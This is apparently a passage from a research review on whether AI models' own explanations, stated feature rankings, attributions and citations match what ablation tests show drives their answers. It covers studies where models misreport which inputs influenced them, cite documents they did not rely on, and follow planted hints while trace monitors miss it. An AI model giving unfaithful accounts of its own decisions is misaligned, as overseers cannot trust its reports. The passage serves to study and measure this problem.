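The low agreement between the stated and ablation rankings may not be due to misreporting. Li and colleagues asked the models which columns matter for predicting the label, not which columns had influenced their own answers. The rows in the example prompt they print even include the correct labels. A model can therefore truthfully rank a useful column first even if it ignores that column in its own predictions. We should then expect a well-informed answer to agree with NMI, and the higher correlations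 of the two commercial models may reflect better knowledge of medicine and credit.

The ablation ranking has a different problem, because LAO measures lost accuracy rather than changed answers. On Adult Income, without labelled examples, GPT-4.1 mini got 47 percent right on a two-way choice. A model already at chance has no accuracy to lose, however much its answers change when a column is removed. The standard deviation of its LAO scores across the 14 columns was 0.01, or about one row in a hundred. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so repeating the experiment could reorder columns with such close scores. This makes the correlation of −0.62 between GPT-4.1 mini's ablation ranking and NMI hard to interpret, even though it is statistically significant.

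### Mutual information as an advance reference

NMI is computed from the same data that the model is asked about, and it measures only how closely a column is associated with the label in that sample. An engineering analysis of the breast cancer table, by contrast, would look at how reliably a laboratory grades a tumour or counts the affected lymph nodes, and at the consequences of a mistake in each. A ranking by NMI can also depend on very small differences. The columns in the German Credit table have an average NMI of 0.006, so their order would probably change in another sample.

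NMI also scores each column separately, so it ignores overlap between columns. The COMPAS table covers defendants whose risk of reoffending was rated by a commercial tool. The two columns with the highest NMI are the tool's score from 1 to 10 and a text version of the same score. Suppose a model relies entirely on this score. Deleting the text version would not hurt its performance, and deleting the number would hurt it only slightly, because the other column is still there. Both columns would rank near the bottom by ablation and at the top by NMI, even though the model and both measurements are working correctly.

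Ablation and normalized mutual information (NMI) can rank columns differently when some columns matter only in combination. In MONK-1, the label is positive if the first two attributes match or if the fifth attribute has its first value. Neither of the first two attributes predicts the label on its own, so each has zero mutual information with it, and the fifth attribute ranks first by NMI. But a model that applies the rule perfectly loses 25 percentage points of accuracy when either of the first two attributes is ablated, and only 17 when the fifth is. For this ideal model, the correlation between the ablation and NMI rankings is just 0.14. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated ranking on MONK-1 agreed more closely with its ablation ranking (a correlation of 0.94) than with the NMI ranking (0.37).

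A correlation near zero between ablation and NMI therefore does not prove that a model relies on the wrong columns, because NMI is close to a sole-source test of the data, while LAO is a leave-one-out test of the model. The information a column adds to all the others would be a better advance reference for LAO, but it is much harder to estimate when there are many columns and few rows.

Even so, some of the disagreement probably reflects how language models use tables. On Adult Income, the columns with the highest NMI are relationship, marital status and capital gain, and the first two overlap heavily. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Llama-8B relied mostly on occupation and years of education. *TabSHAP* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model fine-tuned on the same dataset. It ranked the columns by perturbing the model's inputs, then compared this ranking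 with that of XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Both models relied on capital gain and marital status, but the language model gave more weight to occupation and education. This may be because a language model already associates words such as "professor" with a level of income, while XGBoost has to learn every association from the table.

### Studies that ask about the model's own decisions

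*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used financial tables on topics such as bankruptcy and loans to compare models' statements about the effect of each column with SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. On average, the statements were right a little over 50 percent of the time, which is hardly better than chance if the only options are that a column raises or lowers the prediction.

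*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) measured changes in the model's choice, which avoids the problem with accuracy. It used each model's pattern of choices to infer which attribute drove them, much as policy-capturing studies do with human judges. The models often named an attribute that mattered, but frequently missed the most important one. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 186 of 314 cases (59 percent), while removing the one the model named changed it in 113 (36 percent).

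Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, made a more detailed comparison at the bank BNY. They gave models two tasks with invented data. In the first, a model read the profiles of 100 clients, each with 18 fields such as age, income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisers for each client. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as a harmful request, profanity or a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules).

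Along with each decision, the model had to cite the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. The instructions told it to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether the factor would determine the outcome by itself. Pawar and colleagues then tested both ideas by changing the input:

necessity(f) = share of trials in which the answer changes when factor f is changed

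sufficiency(f) = share of trials in which the answer stays the same when f is kept and the other factors are removed

Each score is based on three trials. For the client profiles, the necessity test replaced a value with a very different one, such as moving an income from the bottom bracket to the top. The sufficiency test replaced the other 17 fields with "unknown" but kept the list of advisers. For the prompts, the researchers deleted either the one risky segment or all the others, and always kept the ordinary request. The necessity and sufficiency tests are leave-one-out and sole-source tests, scored by whether the output changes.

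Pawar and colleagues report averages over eight models, although four of them are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average over eight models | Adviser recommendation | Prompt review |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of cited order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of cited order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
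| An uncited factor has higher necessity than the weakest cited one | 58% | 26% |
| An uncited factor has higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one | 58% | 9% |

These correlations are well above those that Li and colleagues found, but still modest. Swapping two neighbouring factors in a correct ranking of three lowers Spearman's coefficient to 0.5. The correlations also varied widely between models. In prompt review, the correlation with necessity was 0.01 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

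### Uncited factors that matter more

An uncited factor outscored a cited one in more than half of the adviser recommendations, but this is less serious than it sounds because the test is strict. It compares the highest-scoring of the 15 uncited fields with the lowest-scoring of the three cited ones. There are 816 ways to choose three fields out of 18, and if no scores were tied, only one of them would pass, so models that cited fields at random would almost always fail. The rates are lower for prompt review partly because a prompt has at most four risky segments, and few are left once the model has cited three.

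The models still left out influential fields. In adviser recommendation, changing the strongest uncited field altered the decision 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for the field the model cited first, 58 percent for the second and 48 percent for the third. The 70 percent is partly inflated by chance, because picking the highest of 15 scores, each based on three trials, favours scores that happened to come out high. But an operator who monitored only the cited fields would often miss one that mattered about as much as the first one cited.

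In prompt review, models tended to cite the risks that sounded most alarming. They cited jailbreak attempts, when present, more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite but didn't steadily improve their order. It omitted a factor with higher sufficiency in 76 percent of adviser recommendations without reasoning and in 40 percent at the highest reasoning setting. The correlation between the cited order and necessity rose from 0.19 without reasoning to 0.45 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.35 at the highest. In adviser recommendation, Opus 4.6 omitted factors with higher sufficiency less often than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet put the factors it cited in a better order.

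Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because the necessity and sufficiency scores rank the cited factors differently, and a single list can't match both. In adviser recommendation, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. The size of the necessity scores also depends on how much the experimenter changes a value. In a side test on prompt review, the factor cited first had a necessity score of 0.71 when replaced by a segment from a contrasting risk category, but 0.31 when replaced by one that expressed the same risk in different words. With the milder change, the three cited factors scored almost the same.

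Clients' income, net worth and investible assets usually rise together, so changing one field alone can produce an unusual profile, such as a low income with a large fortune. Some of the measured necessity may therefore come from the model's response to that profile.

### Why a repeatable ranking can be wrong

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for the three factors. Twelve let the model name the factors in its own words, and one required names from a fixed list. They measured instability as the share of the three positions whose text changed when they repeated the question. The fixed list reduced instability from 93 to 24 percent in adviser recommendation and from 86 to 24 percent in prompt review. Much of this improvement came only from consistent wording, because "income" and "annual earnings" no longer counted as different factors. The fixed names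 made it possible to test the rankings, but were not evidence that the rankings were correct.

Agreement between models is equally weak evidence that their reports are accurate. In adviser recommendation, the four GPT-5.4 settings largely agreed on which factors to cite and ranked the factors they had in common in almost the same order (average agreement 0.94). Yet all four regularly omitted factors that influenced their decisions more than ones they cited. A shared belief about what should matter when choosing an adviser would produce this pattern. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study similarly explained their choices by quality. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* also concludes that a more reproducible report isn't necessarily closer to how the model decides.

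An extreme example in Li and colleagues' results is MONK-2, another artificial table, whose columns have the uninformative names a1 to a6. Seven of the nine models had exactly the same correlation, 0.03, between their stated ranking and NMI. All seven probably listed the columns in table order, which would give this value. Their ablation rankings differed, so the correlations between stated and ablation rankings ran from −0.77 for Gemma-1B to 0.89 for Llama3-8B, the latter reported as statistically significant. If Llama3-8B did just copy the column order, its apparent faithfulness on this table is a coincidence.

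Unstable reports limit the agreement an audit can find, but a model can also give the same wrong report every time. Detecting this requires comparing the report with the model's behaviour or with weights that experimenters have trained into the model.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A model's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't rank the columns correctly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They used seven datasets, including breast cancer recurrence, Pima and income prediction. A model judged one case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a similar real case that differed in at most two columns. It guessed once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement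 that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, the gain is 20 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and found a gain for every model, from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about its decisions that an outsider can't get from general knowledge of the task. The result is consistent with the low correlations in the column rankings, because a model may correctly explain that a patient's age decided one case but be unable to describe accurately how it uses age across a whole table.

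But some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 6 and 15 percent were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In the income dataset, this happened about 1.4 times as often when the two people differed in education and about 1.25 times as often when they differed in occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had no effect. Mayne and colleagues therefore doubt that the models were hiding social bias, and suggest that models have difficulty describing how they use the concepts most relevant to the task. The fine-tuned language model in *TabSHAP* gave education and occupation more weight than XGBoost did, so explanations may be least reliable for some of the columns that language models use most.

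## Vision-language models asked what a missing image or text would change

A model's ranking of table columns is hard to check because no single experiment shows which column ranks third. Javadov and colleagues avoided this problem by having vision-language models, which take text and images together, predict what they would answer if given different sets of inputs.

### How the test works

The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models with 2 to 35 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They worked on four tasks, each with two inputs:

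| Task | First input | Second input | Items | How the inputs relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary | Poster | 625 summaries of 300 films | Varies by film |
| Parity of a function (even, odd or neither) | Formula | Graph | 384 | Same information |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table of capacities | Drawing | 128 | Same information |
| Driving questions | Three camera views | The other three views | 55 | One set usually holds the decisive view |

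Every item runs with the first input, with the second, and with both. Each condition runs twice, once with a plain prompt for an answer only and once with an assessment prompt for an answer and a report on that answer in one response. The plain-prompt runs record the model's behaviour. Requesting the report in a follow-up question would have been simpler, but the model might then have explained an answer it had never given.

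A model with one input reports the joint answer it expects to give with both, and whether its evidence is sufficient. Suppose it reads the plot of a film, answers "Drama, Crime" and reports that the poster would not change this. The researchers then supply both plot and poster, and the model answers "Crime, Thriller". The answer has changed, but the model predicted no change. Over all the items in a setting,

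predicted change = share of items where the stated joint answer differs from the current answer

executed change = share of items where the actual joint answer differs from the current answer

and the gap is executed change minus predicted change.

The model is given both inputs and predicts the answer it would give from each one alone. These predictions determine its stated attribution, which is first input only, second only, either, or both needed. Its actual answers in the plain runs determine its executed attribution.

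### Predicted and executed change

The four tasks, ten models and two single-input conditions make 80 settings. Executed change exceeded predicted change in 78 of them. In the other two, restoring the missing input changed no answers. The table gives medians over the 20 settings for each task, and the last column gives the median of the individual gaps.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Gap |
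|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 58.1 points |
| Parity | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.3 points |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4 points |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 23.6 points |

The size of the gaps is stronger evidence than the count of 78. A model that always repeats its current answer has a predicted change of zero, so its executed change can't be lower than predicted. In 34 of the 40 settings on the two mathematical tasks, the models predicted no changes.

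The film figure also depends on a strict rule that counts adding or dropping one genre as a new answer. Javadov and colleagues rescored the open-weight models by overlap, meaning the number of genres the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Counting lists with an overlap of at least 0.75 as the same answer lowered median executed change from 72 to 63 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, it fell to 22 percent, compared with a predicted 0.4 percent. The 0.5 threshold is very loose, since it treats "Drama, Romance" as the same answer as "Drama, Romance, Action, Horror", but the drop to 22 percent suggests that many of the changes were partial edits to a list.

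A more serious problem is that the models' answers changed with the prompt even when their inputs stayed the same. When the open-weight models had one input, switching from the plain prompt to the assessment prompt changed a median of 60 percent of their answers on film, 4 percent on parity, 17 percent on flow and 19 percent on driving. On every task, this is more than half the rate of executed change. The main results compare an answer from the assessment prompt with one from the plain prompt, so the switch could account for some of the executed change. When Javadov and colleagues used the plain prompt for both answers, median executed change on film genres fell to 61 percent, but executed change still exceeded predicted change in 60 of the 64 open-weight settings.

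This check removes the effect of switching prompts, but not the models' sensitivity to any change in their input. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this sensitivity from the effect of the poster's content. A model may correctly predict that the poster's content won't affect its output, yet the output may still change because an image was added. Adding an irrelevant image instead of the poster would help to distinguish these effects, because any change it caused could not come from information about the film.

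### Claims that the evidence is sufficient

The models rarely chose "insufficient", the response for too little information. They chose it for a median of 12 percent of film inputs and 17 percent of driving questions, and almost never on the mathematical tasks.

In the film cases, the models' flags were only slightly more accurate than random flags would have been. Restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 78 percent of flagged cases, compared with about 70 percent of cases overall. Javadov and colleagues describe these reports as precise because of the 78 percent figure. The flags were much more informative on the driving questions, where restoring the input changed the answer in a median of 100 percent of flagged cases, compared with 29 percent overall.

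The flags caught only 14 percent of the changed film answers and 59 percent of the changed driving answers. Javadov and colleagues call the missed cases silent sufficiency failures. In the pesto example, one would occur if the assistant had only the photo and reported that the photo was enough to answer the question, but would have answered differently with the page.

### Stated and executed attribution

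Reports made with both inputs present showed a similar pattern. Each cell gives the stated share of items, followed by the executed share, pooled over the ten models.

| Attribution | Film genres | Parity | Maximum flow | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 48.8% / 25.5% | 5.5% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 28.7% | 30.4% / 21.6% |
| Second input only | 8.3% / 16.9% | 1.8% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 5.8% | 27.2% / 14.3% |
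| Either suffices | 28.6% / 19.6% | 92.6% / 80.9% | 88.3% / 54.6% | 41.3% / 59.3% |
| Both needed | 14.3% / 38.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 2.1% / 10.9% | 1.1% / 4.9% |

The models' self-reports understated the need for both inputs on all four tasks, most clearly on film genres. On that task, the self-reports attributed the answer to the plot alone almost twice as often as the plot alone reproduced it.

On the mathematical tasks, the models' answer that "either suffices" was correct about the data, because a formula and its graph contain the same information. The models gave this answer even though the prompts never mentioned the equivalence. But it was a less accurate description of their own performance. In the plain runs, accuracy was higher with text than with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons, by a median of 14 points on parity and 32 points on maximum flow. An engineer who treated the drawing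 as a full backup for the table of capacities would therefore overestimate how well the system would work without the table.

Javadov and colleagues report item-by-item agreement for the two smallest Gemma models, with medians of 42 percent on film genres, 58 percent on parity, 27 percent on maximum flow and 45 percent on driving. In their judgements about single inputs, the models more often credited an input that didn't reproduce the answer (a median of 25 percent across the tasks) than denied credit to one that did (8 percent).

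### Driving questions with an annotated camera

In the driving task, the stated and executed attributions can also be compared with a reference set in advance. The questions come from a benchmark by Wang and colleagues (2026), which pairs six camera views from around a car with an annotation of the camera that supports the answer. Javadov and colleagues split the six cameras into two sets of three using a fixed scrambling rule that ignores the annotation. The annotated camera is in the first set for 25 questions and in the second for 27. For the other three, the annotators found no single decisive view.

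The annotation predicts performance, since every model was more accurate with the set that contained the decisive camera than with the other set, by a median of 28 points. Across 504 combinations of model and question, the stated attribution included only the set with the decisive camera in 283 cases (56 percent), and the executed attribution did in 152 (30 percent). The stated attribution was significantly closer to the annotation for seven of the ten models, and the executed attribution for none.

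Part of the difference arises because the executed attribution often can't single out a set. When each set alone leads to the same answer as all six views, the result is "either", which happened in 61 percent of executed cases and 41 percent of stated ones. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 86 and 91 percent of the questions correctly with the two sets separately, and 95 percent with all six cameras. It could usually answer correctly without the annotated view, perhaps because other views or the wording of the options provided enough information. Among cases that named one set, the stated attribution matched the annotation 97 percent of the time and the executed attribution 87 percent.

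The models in these results may have used the decisive camera and reported this correctly, while the ablation missed it because another camera could take its place. Or they may have named the camera that obviously ought to matter, as the commercial models may have done when they ranked table columns. Javadov and colleagues note that a stated attribution can name the annotated set even if the answer didn't depend on it.

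The annotation is also easy to guess because the front camera is decisive on 38 of the 52 annotated questions. Always naming the set that contains the front camera should match about 84 percent of the annotations, since that set would also contain the decisive camera on about two-fifths of the other questions. Models did better than this when they named a single set, though they may have done so mainly on easy questions. With only 55 questions, one answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points, and Javadov and colleagues treat the task as a targeted probe.

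### Wording checks

In the standard prompt for a single input, Javadov and colleagues told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and for every task except driving they called this "the expected answer". That phrase could keep predicted change low, so they tried four other wordings with Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing the cue raised median predicted change on film genres from 10 to 32 percent, while executed change was 69 percent, so a good part of the gap on that task came from the prompt. On the mathematical tasks, predicted change stayed at or near zero under every wording. Of the 64 comparisons with a new wording, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52, equal in eight and lower in four.

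Most of the study ran with extended reasoning switched off, because some models otherwise reached their output limit before answering. A repeat with reasoning switched on worked for the two smallest Gemma models, and the gap remained in all 16 of their settings. Reasoning helped when the models had only a film poster. The smallest Gemma model called the poster insufficient in 57 percent of cases, up from 6 percent. However, it predicted that the plot would change its answer in 46 percent of cases, and the plot actually changed it in 93 percent.

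Asking the open-weight models for a report also lowered their scores by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on maximum flow with both inputs. These findings therefore describe models that have to account for their answers, and the same models may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that tests that compare a model's outputs with each other measure self-consistency and can't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's internal computation. Javadov and colleagues accept this and limit their claims to behaviour.

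How much the objection matters depends on what the report is for. An operator deciding whether to wait for a failed camera needs only a correct prediction of what the model would do with the restored view. A user who wants to know which input produced a particular answer needs more than that prediction if the inputs are redundant.

The objection also weakens the evidence from correct predictions more than from wrong ones. If a model states that the poster won't change its answer and the poster does, the statement was wrong whatever happened inside the model. But a model may predict correctly without self-knowledge, since in a typical parity setting, one that repeats its answer is right about 93 percent of the time.

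### Reasoning traces

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be read as a statement of where the answer came from, but two results that Javadov and colleagues cite are reasons for caution. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) used Shapley values to measure how much text and images contributed to vision-language models' outputs. Text contributed more than the image on every task, but the image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers. An explanation may therefore make an answer seem more dependent on the image than it was. Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote detailed descriptions of, and reasoning about, images they had not been given.

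In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) first examined how answers develop during reasoning in 18 models. They cut off each reasoning trace after successive steps and recorded which answer the model favoured each time. Many models had settled on their final answer before the first step or within the first few, and later steps usually reinforced it. Models trained to reason revised their answers more and gained more accuracy from longer traces. Reasoning produced after a model has settled on an answer is weak evidence of how it chose that answer.

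They then tested four of these models to see whether a reader could tell from the trace which input had driven the answer. They used geometry problems in which the whole question appears inside the image, and added a line of text suggesting a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. The image contains everything needed, so a model that follows the hint is relying on text when it should rely on the image. They kept only problems that the model usually solved without a hint, sampled ten responses with and without it, and calculated

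total effect = P(hinted answer, with hint) − P(hinted answer, without hint)

Most hints made the models more likely to give the wrong answer, and the professor's opinion influenced them more than the user's. The exception was a subtle hint presented as a line of debugging output, which had little effect in text form.

A second model, the monitor, read the traces under two different instructions. Under one, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Under the other, it judged only whether the first model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The score combined how often the monitor correctly flagged influenced answers with how often it correctly cleared the rest.

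The two instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen2.5-VL family, rarely mentioned the hint, so the monitor that looked for hints did worse on them. But their short traces often contained visible mistakes. In one example, a model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, found no matching option, and chose the hinted 90 degrees. The monitor that looked for hints classified the model as having ignored the hint, while the one that judged text against image flagged that the answer didn't follow from the diagram.

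The results were reversed for the two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, which often mentioned the hint openly. One derived the correct length several times, noted that the professor disagreed, and gave the professor's answer. A monitor told about hints can catch this easily, but monitors without that information often mistook the long, coherent geometry for genuine use of the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues got similar scores with GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor in a small check on one hint and two models. People who read traces from a deployed system usually won't know which misleading text to look for, so the harder task of monitoring without information about hints is the realistic one.

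### Text, video and audio with the same content

The hint experiments add misleading text to an image that already contains the answer. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, started instead with a written passage, a video and a sound clip that all present the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asked for a fact about it. They then replaced every possible combination of these sources with material about something else, which gave eight versions of each of 255 questions. They tested ten models on these versions, using both real and computer-generated clips.

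People could identify the subject from any one source 93 to 95 percent of the time. By that standard, set before looking at the models, the three sources deserve about equal weight. The models didn't rely on them equally. The table gives averages for the computer-generated clips, and its Shapley values are calculated from the average accuracy in each condition.

| Measure | Text | Video | Audio |
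|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when only this source is replaced | 20 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| Accuracy when only this source is intact | 80% | 69% | 36% |
| Shapley value | 27 points | 15 points | −4 points |

Text ranked first on all three measures. Replacing the passage left two good sources that agreed, so a model that followed the majority would have lost little. The loss of 20 points suggests that models often followed the false passage instead. Because false text pushes models towards a wrong answer, this figure probably overstates what they would lose if the text were missing. Al Nazi and colleagues also caution that the passages may be richer than the clips in ways that the recognition test didn't measure.

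Seven of the ten models had a negative value for audio. Much of this comes from a change in what counts as correct, though Al Nazi and colleagues take it as a sign that audio actively harms the models. The right response is almost always to abstain when all three sources are false and to give the factual answer when one is intact. Gemini 2.0 scored 81.8 percent with everything replaced and 10.2 percent with only the audio intact. The Shapley formula treats this as a loss of 71.6 points caused by adding genuine audio and gives it a weight of one third, which contributes −23.9 points to the model's total audio value of −24. With the text and video intact, replacing the audio changed Gemini's accuracy by less than half a point.

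The other models fit this explanation. The three with positive Shapley values for audio, VideoLLaMA2, Phi-4 and Uni-MoE-2, also abstained least when every source was false. They started from a low score, so adding genuine audio appeared to help. The low accuracy with audio alone shows that the models use sound poorly, but the sign of the Shapley value depends mostly on how readily a model abstains.

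The answer format can also reverse the ranking of sources in a sole-source test. Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options for two versions of Qwen3-Omni. Replacing the text still lowered accuracy the most when the other two sources were intact. But with only the text intact, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 1 and 4 percent, making text the weakest source on its own.

Abstaining is also a way of reporting that the evidence is insufficient, and the models did it both too rarely and too often. Human annotators judged that 98 percent of the cases with three false sources called for abstention, but no model abstained in more than 82 percent of them. When one source was intact, the annotators almost always found an answer, yet Gemini 2.0 abstained 44 percent of the time. The vision-language models in Javadov and colleagues' study seldom reported having too little evidence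 when a source was missing, but contradictory sources, together with an explicit option to abstain, can make a model abstain too often.

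## Models citing documents, audio and video

Assistants that answer from retrieved documents usually attach a citation to each sentence. A shopper asking about a pesto might read "Contains cashews [2]", where 2 is the shop's page. The citation is a form of stated reliance, and an experimenter can test it by removing the page and seeing whether the claim changes.

### Correct and faithful citations

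A citation is correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the model relied on the document when it wrote the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call it post-rationalisation when a model writes a sentence from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to fit. They estimated that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful.

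In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this kind of test with a control. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it and ran the question again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

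The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. The added words caused these moves, because without them the input is identical to the original and the citation stays where it was. In another version of the test, the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. All the original answers cited that passage, and 79 to 90 percent of the new answers did, so adding the words made the citation less common. The control matters more in this version, because the 79 to 90 percent alone would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

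Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points. Developers who want faithful citations may therefore have to train models to report influence directly.

This test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't measure whether the answer depended on that passage. The altered cartoon summary does contain part of the answer, so a model that read those words and cited them wasn't entirely wrong. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) may explain why the citations moved. It traced the internal components that lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add a citation and found that they rely heavily on matching names between the document and the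 question. The study covered only one small model with one document at a time, and it did not trace how the model produced the answer.

### Removing or replacing a cited document

*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which correct citations poorly reflected which documents influenced the model's output. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that annotators had marked as evidence. The experimenters removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. One of the two cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations.

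This is a single example, and its definition of influence is broad because it includes changes to citations. Deleting a document can also renumber the ones after it, which may look like a change of evidence. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) avoids this by giving every document a permanent identifier.

A cited document may have little influence because the model can already answer the question without it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that a model may answer "Paris" with or without a passage that names Paris. They therefore tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 120 questions that it already answered from memory, using both passages that supported its answer and passages edited to support a different one. The model gave its original answer 119 times when the passage supported it. When the passage was edited, the model followed the passage 75 times,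 gave its original answer 37 times and gave some other answer eight times. Shuffling the words of the edited passage roughly halved the share of questions on which the model followed it, so the model was responding to the content and not just to the presence of extra text.

Yu and colleagues caution that this conflict doesn't show where the model's original answer came from, when the passage agreed with its memory. A model may answer from memory when the two agree and still follow the passage when they disagree. Memory and the passage are redundant when they agree, and the experimenter can't delete the model's memory to find out which one it used.

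### Attribution by random ablation

Removing documents one at a time misses redundant ones, while testing every combination takes too long. ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random sets of sources instead. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, set out the general procedure. The experimenter first lets the model answer and keeps that answer, Y, fixed. The next step is to choose a random set of sources, commonly by keeping each one with a probability of one half, and to compute how likely the model is to produce Y from that set alone. After repeating this step, typically between 32 and 128 times, the experimenter fits a linear model:

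log p(Y | sources kept) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was removed. The weight wᵢ is the source's attribution score. ContextCite fits the weights with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many small weights to exactly zero, which is useful when only a few of many sources matter.

Keeping the answer Y fixed saves time because the model doesn't have to write a new one for each set, and it removes the randomness of generating text. But the score then depends on the exact wording of Y. If the model would have given the same answer in different words, the probability of Y falls even though the content hasn't changed.

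The linear fit detects redundant sources. Suppose two documents are copies of each other, and including either or both raises the score by 40 points. Each copy makes a difference only when the other is missing, which happens in half of the random sets, so each gets a weight of about 20. The leave-one-out test would give both zero. But the weights shrink as the number of copies grows. With three copies, each gets 10, and with five, each gets 2.5. Shapley values for the same copies would always add up to 40. When a fact appears many times in a long file, the weight of each copy can therefore be too small to distinguish from noise. *One Fact, Many Places*, which studies such files, ran ContextCite with 64 and 128 random ablations per question.

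Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to check attribution scores. The top-k drop removes the k sources with the highest scores and records how much less likely the answer becomes:

top-k drop = log p(Y | all sources) − log p(Y | all sources except the top k)

With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the answer is a tenth as likely as before. A larger drop means the method found sources with more influence on the answer.

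The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing any set of sources. For each of m new random sets, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of Y. For example, suppose three documents have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The predictions are 4 for keeping the first and second, 3 for the first and third, and 1 for the second and third. If the actual probabilities of Y follow the same order, the LDS is 1.

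A method that finds the most important source but orders the others at random gets the best possible top-1 drop and a poor LDS. The LDS uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the effects. Both measures use ablation results as the ground truth, so they can't show whether an ablation score reflects what the model would do in a different kind of test. Some evidence on this comes from Yu and colleagues, who used ContextCite to predict whether Llama would follow the passage or its memory in 112 conflicts between the two. Given one conflict where Llama followed the passage and one where it followed its memory, ContextCite would rank them correctly 87 percent of the time. A simpler measure, how far the model's internal state moved when the passage changed, achieved 96 percent.

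### OmniTrace

Ablation is especially slow for recordings, because the model must run on the whole clip again for each second removed. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliance from attention instead. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each part of the input as it generates each token. *OmniTrace* adds up the attention from a sentence's tokens to each source, averaged over the last third of the model's layers. A source is a text passage, an image, or about one second of audio or video. *OmniTrace* labels a source as evidence if its total is at least 1.5 times the average for the other sources of the same type.

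Yan and colleagues compared this method with leave-one-out, ContextCite, the model's own citations and evidence marked by human annotators. They used 300 questions about videos, 249 about audio clips and 400 about long documents. Each document question came with 15 passages and images, and annotators had marked about a fifth of these as evidence. They tested each method by hiding the sources it ranked highest and measuring how much less likely the model's original answer became, compared with hiding the same number of random sources.

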